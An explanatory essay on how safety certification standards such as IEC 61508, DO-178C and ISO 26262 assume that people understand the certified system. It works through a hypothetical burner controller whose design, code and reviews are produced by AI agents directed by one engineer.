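# What safety certification assumes about human understanding of the certified system

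## How safety certification works, and where agent-written software enters it

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an accredited body, that a system meets its safety requirements. Aircraft controls, railway signals, infusion pumps and the shutdown systems of chemical plants all go through some version of it before anyone may rely on them. Most of these systems now contain software. The standards for that software assume that teams of people write the requirements, design and code, and that other people read what they produce. AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as compilers and test runners, can now produce much of this material under the direction of a single engineer. How far certification depends on somebody understanding the system is therefore a practical question. Understanding here means that a named person can explain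 how the design meets its safety requirements and predict what a change would do.

The worry is older than AI. Before the 1980s, shutdown logic ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems at all, as Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recounts. Engineers knew relays well and could see fairly easily what a relay circuit would do. Software was harder to see through and to verify, its faults could stay hidden for years, and it was so easy to change that every update might bring in a new fault. Industry bodies responded by writing down how to develop such software with enough care, and the first edition of IEC 61508 came out in 1998. The main standards today are these:

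- IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and committees have adapted it for particular sectors.
- ISO 26262 applies the approach to road vehicles.
- DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft and has a separate ancestry, older than IEC 61508.
- EN 50716 covers railway software and replaced the better-known EN 50128 in 2023.
- IEC 62304 covers the software in medical devices.

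Who makes the finding depends on the industry. Aviation authorities approve aircraft. For a product under IEC 61508, an outside company usually issues the certificate. Lundteigen names two that engineers recognise internationally, Exida and the German TÜV group. Manufacturers mostly use IEC 61508 to certify components, which plant builders then assemble into a safety system under a sector standard.

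### From hazard to assessment

A hypothetical industrial gas burner has an electronic shutdown controller. If the flame goes out while gas keeps flowing, the furnace fills with an explosive mixture. The controller monitors the flame and closes the gas valves if the flame goes out.

IEC 61508 divides the life of such a controller into 16 phases. The first five concern the burner, before anyone designs a safety system for it. Engineers define which equipment the analysis covers and look for ways it could hurt someone, often in a workshop where designers, operators and maintenance staff consider each way the process could deviate from its intended operation. They estimate how often each hazardous event would happen and how bad it would be, compare that with the risk the company or the authorities accept, and assign the remaining risk reduction needed to particular safety functions, such as closing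 the gas valves when the flame goes out.

Three planning phases follow, and then the two phases that matter most to a manufacturer. In phase 9 the engineers write the safety requirements specification, which lists each safety function and how dependable it must be. In phase 10 they build the system. For software, this means producing detailed requirements, a design, code and tests. The engineers verify each step by checking that its output meets the requirements from the step before. Once the controller is on site, they validate it, which is a broader check that the finished system does what safety requires in real use. Operation and modification can then last 10 to 30 years, and a modification sends the work back to whichever earlier phase it affects.

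Functional safety assessment covers all of this work. Someone independent of the work judges whether the project has achieved safety, and the standard requires more independence as the stakes rise. The assessor sees the controller but mostly sees documents.

### Integrity levels and systematic faults

An integrity level sets how strict the requirements are. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. Cars have ASIL A to D, and aircraft software has Level D up to Level A. A SIL applies to a safety function rather than a whole device, so calling the burner controller "SIL 3" means only that its flame-loss function has to meet SIL 3.

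Each SIL has a numerical target that depends on how often the function must act. The target is a probability of failing on demand if the function must act less than once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour if it must act more often or continuously, with once a year counted in the second group. Suppose this burner loses its flame several times a year. SIL 3 then means between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or at worst one in ten million hours.

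Those numbers suit hardware, which wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out or break. A mistake in the burner's code is there from the day someone makes it, and it causes a failure every time the triggering inputs occur. This is a systematic fault, meaning one built in by a mistake in requirements, design or code. Adding a second identical controller protects against a burnt-out component but not against a wrong line of code, because both controllers contain that line.

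IEC 61508 therefore sets no explicit failure rate for software, as Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The numerical targets apply to whole safety functions and concern random failures, while the standard classes every software failure as systematic. (Ladkin does not necessarily accept the distinction between random and systematic failures.) For software, the SIL determines how rigorous the methods should be. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a set of templates for assessors, reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard. The lowest grade covers techniques with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as black-box tests that rely on the tester's judgement. The middle grade has objective criteria, such as a measure of how much of the code the tests exercised.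 The highest grade is systematic reasoning that the required property holds, such as a formal proof. The suggested minimum is the lowest grade for SIL 1 and 2, the middle grade "where available" for SIL 3, and the highest available grade for SIL 4.

### What testing can and cannot show

It would be simpler to run the software for long enough to see whether it fails. The trouble is how long.

Assume that failures arrive at random with a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is then e^(−λT). A tester who wants to rule out a rate as bad as λ with confidence C needs a test that software this bad would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives

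T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The numerator is about 4.6 for 99% confidence and about 3 for 95%. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one in 10⁹ hours. Demonstrating that at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or some 525,000 years on one machine. Demonstrating the burner's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence takes about 30 million failure-free hours. Ladkin works out the requirement for each SIL. The years are for one unit running continuously.

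| Level | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands (95%) | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours (95%) | Years on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

Two papers from 1993 made this argument famous. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if a person with no prior opinion watches software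 run without failure for some period, they should give it a 50:50 chance of doing so for the same period again.

Debugging does not solve this problem, because its returns diminish. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first and get fixed, leaving the rare ones, which can be numerous. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to find out is another long test run.

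Having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output doesn't help much either. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. But different programmers find the same inputs hard. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent.

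The table shows where there are exceptions. If the burner lost its flame less than once a year, its function would fall under the per-demand measure, and SIL 3 would take about 3,000 simulated flame losses without a failure. At one a minute, that would take 50 hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their own earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit and accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests still leave other doubts, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each test as a pass or a fail can be trusted.

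The formula's conditions are also stricter than they look. The test inputs must follow the same distribution as the inputs in service, and somebody must notice every failure. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning and had been built to avoid it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours without a jammer would have revealed this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4, but Part 7 acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

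### What fills the gap

Testing falls far short for the burner as specified. A manufacturer that runs 100 controllers on test benches for a year collects under 900,000 hours, about 3% of the 30 million hours needed. This is the main reason certifiers judge the development process as well as the test results. They check that competent people did the hazard analysis, that each requirement leads to a piece of design and a test, and that somebody reviewed each output. The 61508 Association's templates define a review as a process in which someone examines an output of the software lifecycle for comment and approval. The templates call for reviews throughout development, by people competent in the activity under review.

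A good process justifies less confidence than one might hope, at least statistically. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has succeeded on all n past projects, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer with no other information. Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. In their 2011 article, they called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what anyone may claim about a system just because its makers followed the practices for a given SIL. They also paraphrased the aviation approach of the time, in terms some readers thought a caricature, saying that it was to demand a very low failure probability, admit that nobody can prove it, and certify by some other, insufficient method.

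Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think that assigning probabilities to design faults wastes effort and invites self-deception. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend existing practice, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading. They wanted regulators either to admit that their confidence was limited or to set less demanding targets for some systems early in their working lives.

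The 1993 paper shows that an observer who wants to finish with very high confidence after a feasible test must start with very high confidence. In one of its examples, the test lasts a thousand hours and the goal is a median of a million hours to failure, so the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand. In practice, much of that prior belief comes from engineers who have read the design, argued over it and concluded that it is sound. The belief can come from any source, provided there are good grounds for it. A proof could supply some of those grounds, and so could a long record of very similar products, but most projects rely on reviews and engineering judgement for much of the confidence that test results cannot provide.

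### Agents in the lifecycle

How much of this work agents can do has changed quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that capabilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR's original chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months, and that the exponential gains have continued on tasks with checkable answers. The trend looks more reliable than the figures for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's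 data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while plausible errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Agents do best on tasks whose results can be checked, and writing code that must compile, pass its tests and obey a coding standard is close to that kind of task. Safety work also involves judgements that can't be checked in the same way, such as whether a hazard list is complete. Newsroom America reports that results were weaker when METR tried tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models had moved from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year. Everyday work is also harder than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart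 with OpenAI's and Google's own data, and found that, at an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's.

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of a coding assistant used in car software, a safety-related industry. Zinovyeva and colleagues built the assistant with engineers at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, and nine developers used it for two weeks on live production projects. It could generate a function, edit one, or verify code against rules modelled on automotive coding standards. Developers used the verify tool most, including on code they had written themselves. The generated C code broke fewer of the rules than the company's own shipped code, but Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to how their simple pattern-matching checkers score code, not to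 better code. A two-week pilot with nine developers cannot show how common such tools are in the industry. The assistant's role was also limited to writing individual functions, and every change still had to go through review before it could enter the codebase.

Agents do much more of the work on the hypothetical burner controller, which has 40,000 lines of code. One engineer directs them. They turn the safety requirements into detailed software requirements, then produce the design, code, tests and review records. When a test fails, they rewrite the module and run the tests again, and the old version's failure-free hours become weak evidence for the new one. The assessor receives the same documents that a conventional project would deliver, probably in better order. In a conventional project, a review record exists because somebody read the design. Here, the records would look the same whether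 the engineer had read all of the design, parts of it or only the summaries.

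## What the standards require of designs, reviews and safety arguments

IEC 61508 requires a design that people can comprehend, but a design can meet that requirement without anyone comprehending it. This hardly mattered while people wrote the designs, since it is hard to design a shutdown controller without understanding much of it. It matters for the burner project, where agents write the design and the engineer may read only summaries. Several clauses in the main standards have a similar gap between what they require and what has to be true for them to do any good.

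### Comprehensible and simple designs

Clause 7.4.2.2 of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, requires a design method that helps designers control complexity, express matters such as timing and data flow, and verify the result. According to the 61508 Association's templates for the 2010 edition, the assessor should also find evidence of "comprehensibility by developers and others who must understand the design". But nothing identifies the "others" or tests how well anyone understands the design.

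The burner project would easily meet most of the rest of the assessor's checklist for this clause. The design specification needs a revision number, a recognised method, a suitable tool, a review and an approval. Agents can supply state diagrams for the flame-loss logic and class diagrams for the rest, all in standard notation. The item requiring the software designers to be the ones named in the project plan is awkward, because whoever wrote it presumably had people in mind.

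The clause is still useful here, because a well-structured design gives an accident investigator, or whoever takes over the controller in ten years, a chance of working out what the controller does. But a good structure doesn't ensure that anyone has worked this out before the controller goes into service.

IEC 61508-3 also requires designers to keep the safety-related part of the software as small and simple as practicable. The Association explains that a smaller part is less likely to contain errors and should be easier to test. These benefits hold whoever writes the code, and even if nobody reads it, so this requirement depends much less on human understanding. But extra checks against bad inputs can make a program both safer and longer, and the standard's guidance acknowledges that simplicity and defensive design may conflict.

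Understandability appears again in clause 7.4.2.13. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists the clause's 16 "desirable safety properties", which include "simplicity and understandability". These properties are supposed to emerge from following the whole process rather than being built in one at a time, and more than 200 requirements contribute to them. The post leaves open whether this will still work when AI generates the software. The doubt seems reasonable for understandability. In a conventional project, code presumably becomes easier to follow partly because colleagues complain when they can't follow it, and no clause requires them to do so.

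The 2018 edition of ISO 26262-6, the software part of the car standard, requires a software architecture to be comprehensible and simple, among other characteristics. It also requires the design and code of each unit to be simple, readable and comprehensible. Developers achieve this by following set principles. For an architecture, they restrict the size and complexity of components and the size of interfaces. For a unit, they avoid recursion and hidden data flow, and give each function one entry and one exit.

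Tools can check most of these principles, but passing the checks is only indirect evidence that a person could follow the code. Suppose the burner project limits functions to 50 lines, and the agents divide the 40,000 lines into 800 functions of 50 lines each. Each function is easy to read, but working out what happens if the flame fails during a restart might still mean tracing a path through sixty of them. The coding-rule scores in the AUMOVIO pilot had a similar weakness.

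### Reviews of requirements, design and code

The most direct demand for understanding comes early in the lifecycle. Under clause 7.2.2.5 of IEC 61508-3, the software developer, who is normally not the author of the safety requirements, reviews them before implementing them. The Association's assessors check that the developer is competent to understand the implications of the specification, which requires at least a good reading knowledge of any formal notation in it. The people named on the review should also be the ones who design and write the code.

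That last check assumes that a person will write the code. The review is valuable because that person finds out whether the requirements make sense to them. On the burner project, the agents write the code. If the engineer signs the review as "the developer", the signature matches the named role but no longer means that the code's author has understood the requirements.

The Association also tells assessors to look for requirements that people found hard to agree on, or that went through many versions, and to investigate them further. These signs of trouble would be harder to interpret on an agent-written project, because agents can produce many versions in an afternoon for trivial reasons, or settle on a confused requirement in one confidently worded draft.

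For aircraft software, section 6.3 of DO-178C sets out what reviews and analyses must establish. An analysis gives repeatable evidence of correctness. A review is a qualitative assessment, often with a checklist as a guide. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), went through the objectives level by level:

- At Level D, the high-level software requirements must comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and be accurate and consistent.
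- Level C adds that the high-level requirements must be verifiable, follow the project's standards and use accurate algorithms. It also extends the objectives to the low-level requirements (detailed enough to code from), the software architecture and the source code.
- Level B adds compatibility with the target computer, more objectives on verifiability, and independence for some of the checks.
- Level A mainly adds further independence and stricter checks on the testing.

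No objective requires anyone to review source code at Level D. At the higher levels, the objectives concern the documents and the code, and none mentions the reviewer's understanding, although a compliance review needs that understanding or an equivalent substitute.

Suppose the burner's safety requirement is to close the valves within one second of losing the flame. A low-level requirement has the controller read the flame sensor every 400 milliseconds and act after three consecutive readings without a flame. If the flame goes out just after a reading, the third reading without a flame comes 1.2 seconds later, so the design fails. A traceability table would link the two requirements correctly but would not show this conflict. To find it, a person or a tool has to work out what the two requirements imply together.

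DO-178C leaves a lot to whoever checks compliance. It does not define "accuracy", for instance, so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that an agreed definition exists outside the document. However, DO-178C counts information as verifiable if a person or a tool can check it, so it does not require a human reader everywhere. An applicant who wanted a tool to check compliance would have to show that the tool can be trusted to do so.

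IEC 61508 gives more detail on how a review works in Part 7, its catalogue of techniques. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reproduces the first edition of that part, from 2000, which a 2010 edition has since replaced. Among the techniques for electronic design, that first edition describes inspections and walk-throughs in nearly the same words. Both aim to reveal discrepancies between a specification and its implementation, and in both the participants write down their doubts so that someone can resolve them. The inspector takes the active role in an inspection while the author is passive, whereas in a walk-through the author actively takes the inspector through the work.

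For software, the catalogue lists Fagan inspections, a formal procedure from the 1970s with stages for planning, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. These inspections are meant to cover the specification, design, code and tests. The catalogue also lists the code walk-through, in which a team picks a small set of test cases and traces each by hand through the program's logic. The Association suggests that a peer review is probably enough for requirements at SIL 1, with more formal techniques such as Fagan inspections at higher levels.

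Of these techniques, the hand-traced walk-through is slow but the hardest to complete without understanding the code, because a reviewer who didn't understand it would get stuck. A reviewer can get through an ordinary inspection without learning much, since someone who understood the code and had no doubts leaves the same short record as someone who understood too little to have any. A walk-through by the author loses part of its purpose when the author is an agent. It used to show whether the person responsible for the design could explain it, and now it shows only that the agent can.

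### Changes

IEC 61508 comes close to requiring developers to predict what a change would do, which is part of understanding as defined earlier. Before modifying software, they must carry out an impact analysis to determine which modules and which other systems the change will affect. According to the Association's guidance, the purpose is to ensure that "the full effect of the change is understood prior to implementation".

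The 2000 catalogue describes the task more mechanically. After the analysis, the developers decide whether to reverify only the changed module, all the affected modules or the complete system, based on how many modules the change affects, how critical they are, and what kind of change it is.

Suppose the engineer fixes the timing problem by having the controller act after two readings instead of three, which cuts the worst case to 0.8 seconds. A dependency tool can list every module that uses the filtered flame signal, including the one that decides whether ignition has succeeded. But the list doesn't show that flames flicker during ignition. Someone who knows both the burner and the code has to realise that the shorter filter may now treat a flicker as a failure and shut the burner down.

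Agents weaken the case for careful impact analysis in one respect. They can rerun every test after every change with little effort, so a project could always retest the complete system instead of relying on having correctly identified the affected modules. But retesting would still miss a flicker that no test includes, and the human reviews would take as much work to repeat as before.

The catalogue does allow for understanding to fade. It advises projects to record decisions and the reasons for them, because maintenance engineers do not always know why the developers made certain choices. The burner's agents could keep an excellent record to use in place of a person's memory, but its value depends on whether the stated reasons actually shaped the design. When the developers are human, a maintenance engineer can sometimes call them and ask.

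### Safety cases

A safety case is an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The best-known definition, in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, requires the argument and its evidence to provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application and environment. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* quotes the definition in full.

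The definition therefore requires the argument to be comprehensible, but not the system. An engineer might argue that every identified hazard has a requirement, every requirement has a test, and every test has passed. Anyone could follow that argument, even if nobody understood the system. The other two adjectives are harder to satisfy with such an argument. To judge whether the case is valid, a reader has to know whether the tests are good evidence that the requirements are met, and that usually takes some knowledge of how the system works.

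Holloway and Graydon object to all three adjectives and omit them when they quote the definition from Issue 6 of the standard. They argue that the adjectives describe a good safety case. A poor one that convinces nobody is still a safety case, and assessors need a name for what they are about to evaluate. They have a point about how to define the term, but it isn't an argument against requiring safety cases to be comprehensible.

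### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

DO-178C lists dozens of objectives but gives little explanation of why meeting them makes software safe enough to fly. Holloway thought this was a problem even though certified software had a good record. He wrote that it is hard to predict whether past success will continue without knowing the reasons for it. The concern applies to agent-written software because someone who changes how software is written needs to know which features of the old process made the software safe.

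In September 2012, NASA and the FAA began a project, later named Explicate '78, to write out the missing argument. In an earlier attempt, the MITRE Corporation had turned the chapters of the previous edition, DO-178B, into a diagram whose top claim was that the document's considerations had been taken into account. Holloway and Graydon wanted to write out the underlying reasoning. Their rules were to stay faithful to the text, speculate as little as possible, and finish writing the argument before judging it.

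They broke the argument into conclusions, premises and "warrants", a warrant being the reason why a set of premises is enough to establish a conclusion. At Level D, the top conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two premises support it:

1. The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements.
2. The executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

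The first premise rests on the Level D objectives for compliance, accuracy and consistency, and traceability. The supporting evidence is the software verification results, a document that records how the developers showed each of these. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation in DO-178C or its supporting material of why these objectives suffice, so the warrant they wrote merely asserts that showing these things is sufficient for Level D. Many of the other warrants are also assertions without explanation.

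#### Correctness and confidence

The project also separated the main argument, about whether the software is correct, from a second argument about how much confidence to place in the first. In a preliminary count, Holloway sorted the 71 objectives for Level A and found that 21 probably belonged in the main argument and 36 in the confidence argument. The other 14 supplied context. An objective belonged in the confidence argument if the software could be correct even when the developers missed that objective. For example, a program may be correct even if the tests never execute some of its statements, so measuring which statements the tests execute adds only confidence.

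In the final version, Holloway and Graydon put the objectives for low-level requirements and source code in the confidence argument too, and several DO-178C experts agreed with moving the low-level requirements there. This bears on what design and code reviews are for. The executable code either meets its high-level requirements or it doesn't, and no amount of reading changes that. Reading gives people grounds for believing that it does. Those grounds are the prior confidence that, on Littlewood and Strigini's argument, a feasible amount of testing cannot supply. If nobody reads the burner's design, the controller may be exactly as safe, but the certifier has less reason to think so. (Holloway and Graydon are careful to add that theirs is not the only possible reconstruction, or necessarily the best.)

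#### Four foundational assumptions

The first paper from this work, Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012), identified four things that DO-178C takes as given:

- *Airworthiness requirements.* The purpose of the document is to meet them, but it does not contain them. Applicants must know which ones apply to their aircraft.
- *Safety through correctness.* A separate safety process has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements. Software that meets its requirements is then safe enough, although correctness and safety are different things in general.
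- *Freedom of process.* Developers may choose their own lifecycle and methods.
- *Standard software engineering practice.* The document relies in large part on ordinary good practice being effective.

The reliance on standard practice matters most for agent-written software. According to the rationale in a companion document to DO-178C, the standard draws heavily on software engineering principles that are "well understood". The rationale gives reasons only for what is specific to aircraft certification and refers readers to the public literature for everything else.

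When the DO-178C committee finished its work in 2011, standard practice was for people to write code and other people to read it. Nobody had to defend this because there was no alternative. Holloway saw two ways for an explicit argument to handle such points. It could stop at "this is standard practice", or it could add the claims and evidence from the literature. An applicant whose agents wrote the software can hardly appeal to standard practice. They could try citing the literature, but much of the literature behind DO-178C concerns people writing and checking software, so they would also need evidence about agents.

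However, DO-178C lets applicants propose alternatives to the activities it describes for meeting each objective, subject to the certification authority's approval. For this reason, Holloway and Graydon treated the activities as suggestions and left almost all of them out of their argument. An applicant could therefore propose that agents, or some other tool, perform a check that a human reviewer would normally perform, and nothing in the wording of a compliance objective rules this out.

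The authority then has to decide whether the alternative meets the objective as well as the usual activity would, but it has little to compare against without a stated reason why the usual activity works. Human review of low-level requirements may work only because reviewers catch mismatches, in which case a tool that catches as many should be acceptable. But it may also work partly because the project ends up with several people who know the design and can deal with later problems, which the tool would not replace. The text gives no way to choose between these explanations.

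#### How adequate is the argument?

Holloway and Graydon judged the argument only after they had finished writing it, and found it adequate in general outline. If the safety process is sound and the system requirements are good, showing that the requirements and then the code are satisfactory refinements supports the conclusion. Most of their observations are about the conditions this depends on.

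If the safety process that precedes software development assigns the wrong level, or the requirements are bad, DO-178C may produce a correct implementation of the wrong thing. They warn that DO-178C alone would not serve communities where software developers usually write their own requirements. The burner project resembles those communities, since the same agents write the detailed requirements and the code.

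DO-178C provides a partial safeguard by requiring developers to pass any "derived" requirement, one that arises during software development, back to the safety engineers. The rule that the controller waits for three readings is an example, because an agent might add it to prevent needless shutdowns. The safeguard works only if someone, or something, recognises the rule as a new requirement rather than a coding detail.

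The argument also depends on the documents that record the evidence. DO-178C lists six characteristics these documents should have, such as being unambiguous and complete. Yet no objective directly requires anyone to show that the high-level and low-level requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon suspect that some assessors insist on this and others don't, which may explain part of the variation in how much effort approvals take. An assessor can infer less from a document that looks finished when agents can write fluent, well-formatted documents in any quantity.

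The warrants are missing even though the committee behind DO-178C tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the specific reasons, and even less on why an objective applied at one level and not another. Holloway and Graydon think that guessing at the reasons themselves would almost certainly have derailed their project at the first outside review. So even the people who wrote DO-178C may not agree on how much a given review depends on the reviewer's understanding.

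They also could not judge in the abstract whether the lower-level arguments were strong enough, because that depends on a real project's requirements, verification results and required degree of confidence. They took this as support for the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products. They thought an alternative approval route could be built around explicit arguments, and in 2018 the FAA was working on one that would replace the long list of objectives with a small set of "overarching properties". Such a route would at least force an applicant with agent-written software to state why the evidence is enough.

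### Where the revisions stand

IEC 61508 is close to a third edition. Voting on the final draft of Part 1 (general requirements) closed on 13 November 2026, according to the record for IEC, which publishes the standard. The final draft of the software part was formally registered on 1 June, according to IEC's entry with the Albanian standards body. Analog Devices expects publication in late 2026 or early 2027.

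The new Part 1 has more detailed requirements on people's competence and on the independence of those who check the work. For the software part, the changes IEC lists include requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and a table of management activities, including traceability, that apply throughout the lifecycle. Agents are well suited to both regression testing and traceability. For the catalogue of techniques, IEC lists a revised annex on evidence from past use and the relocation of two other annexes, but it lists no changes to inspections, walk-throughs or impact analysis. Until the third edition is out, assessors work from the 2010 wording of clause 7.4.2.2.

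The car and aircraft standards change more slowly. ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from 2018, and a third is in preparation. DO-178C is still the version used for aircraft. Its predecessors appeared in 1982, 1985 and 1992, and the committee that wrote it was told to keep it compatible with the 1992 text unless that got in the way of current practice or emerging trends. Many of its assumptions about how people develop software are therefore more than thirty years old.

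| Clause | Assumption | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3, 7.4.2.2: comprehensible design method | Developers and others will use the design to understand the system | Comprehensibility stated; that anyone does understand is implied |
| IEC 61508-3, 7.2.2.5: developer reviews the requirements | The person who will write the code is the one who reads them | Understanding stated in the Association's guidance |
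| ISO 26262-6 (2018): comprehensible, simple architecture and units | Limits on size and structure produce code that people can follow | Comprehensibility stated; a reader is implied |
| DO-178C, 6.3: reviews and analyses | Whoever checks can see what the requirements and code imply | Implied |
| IEC 61508-7 (2000): inspections and walk-throughs | Reviewers understand enough to have doubts, and authors can explain their work | Implied |
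| IEC 61508: impact analysis before a change | Someone can predict the effects of the change | Stated in the Association's guidance; implied in the 2000 catalogue |
| Defence Standard 00-56: safety case | Readers who can follow the argument can also judge its evidence | Comprehensibility of the argument stated; understanding of the system implied |
| DO-178C as a whole: standard software engineering practice | People write the software and other people read it | Reliance on standard practice stated in the rationale; human authors and readers implied |

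## What the standards require of engineers and assessors

The standards also set conditions on people, because a comprehensible design does little good unless somebody capable reads it. Competence is the training, knowledge and experience that a standard requires of a person for a given task. Independence is the separation it requires between the people who make a system and those who check it. The engineer on the burner project could meet every competence requirement and still not know how the controller works. Independence is the more immediate problem, because the rules for SIL 3 require people the project doesn't have.

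### Competence for a task

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-1, the part with the general requirements, covers competence in clauses 6.2.13 to 6.2.15. Clause 6.2.13 requires procedures to ensure that everyone with a responsibility in the lifecycle, including managers, verifiers and assessors, has the competence their particular duties call for. The procedures must also keep that competence up to date and reassess it. Clause 6.2.14 lists what to consider when deciding how much is enough, including:

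- the person's responsibilities and how much supervision they need
- the consequences if the safety system fails, and its integrity level
- the novelty of the design, the design procedures or the application
- the person's previous experience, and its relevance to these duties and this technology
- the person's knowledge of the application area, safety engineering and the law

The specification of competence needs to be stricter when the consequences are worse, the SIL is higher or the novelty is greater. Clause 6.2.15 requires the company to document the competence of everyone involved.

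The mention of design procedures matters most for agent-written software. Directing agents that write an entire design is a very new procedure, so the burner's engineer should have to meet a stricter specification than someone designing a similar controller by hand. But IEC 61508 does not define what that specification should contain. *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment* (Generowicz, 2013) notes that the functional safety standards do not specify how to define or assess competence. The company therefore has to write its own criteria for competence in directing agents, with little past practice to copy.

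A document published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describes a committee draft of IEC 61508 that changed staff competence from a recommendation to a mandatory requirement. It explains that new technology needs new skills, and that organisations can no longer assume their managers have known the staff for years. Curtis (2011), in *A fresh approach to functional safety*, considered the second edition's guidance on competence a significant improvement. An engineer who directs AI agents has a problem similar to the managers', because the supplier may replace the model halfway through the project, and what the engineer has learned about its typical mistakes may no longer apply.

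The car and rail standards also tie competence to the job. ISO 26262-2 (2018), the management part of the car standard, requires organisations to ensure that people have skills and qualifications that match their responsibilities. The 2011 edition of the rail standard EN 50128 describes ten roles, including designer, tester, verifier and assessor, and lists each role's responsibilities and key competencies. Its successor, EN 50716, still organises the work by role.

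The required competence can be narrow. According to The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines*, not everyone has to be an expert in functional safety, but everyone must be competent at their assigned task, such as installing a pressure transmitter.

#### What a certificate shows

Several bodies certify functional safety engineers. Generowicz says the TÜV Rheinland scheme typically involved a three-day course with an exam on the fourth day, and candidates needed an engineering degree or equivalent and three years of experience in the field. Generowicz holds TÜV Rheinland's higher qualification and respects the schemes, but argues that the certificates essentially show training and knowledge rather than competence. An exam can test whether someone understands the safety lifecycle or can calculate a failure probability, but it can't practicably test whether they can write robust software,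 inspect it, or judge how a change affects safety. The burner's engineer can leave writing the software to the agents, but still has to inspect it and judge the changes.

Generowicz recommends competency-based assessment, in which an assessor compares a person's performance with criteria written for the job. These criteria are hard to write because they must be specific enough that the result doesn't depend too heavily on the assessor's opinion. An assessor of the burner's engineer must also decide whether to allow agents during the assessment. If they are allowed, a good result may mostly reflect what the agents can do. Assessing the engineer without them would probably reveal more about safety, because it covers the skills needed to notice an agent's mistake, even though the job seldom uses those skills.

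#### Knowledge of this design

Neither kind would show that the engineer knows this particular controller. A person can be competent to design burner controllers on the day they join a project, before seeing any of its documents. On a conventional project, the engineer gets to know the controller by designing it. On the burner project, the agents do most of that work, so the engineer can satisfy the competence clauses without ever getting to know the controller.

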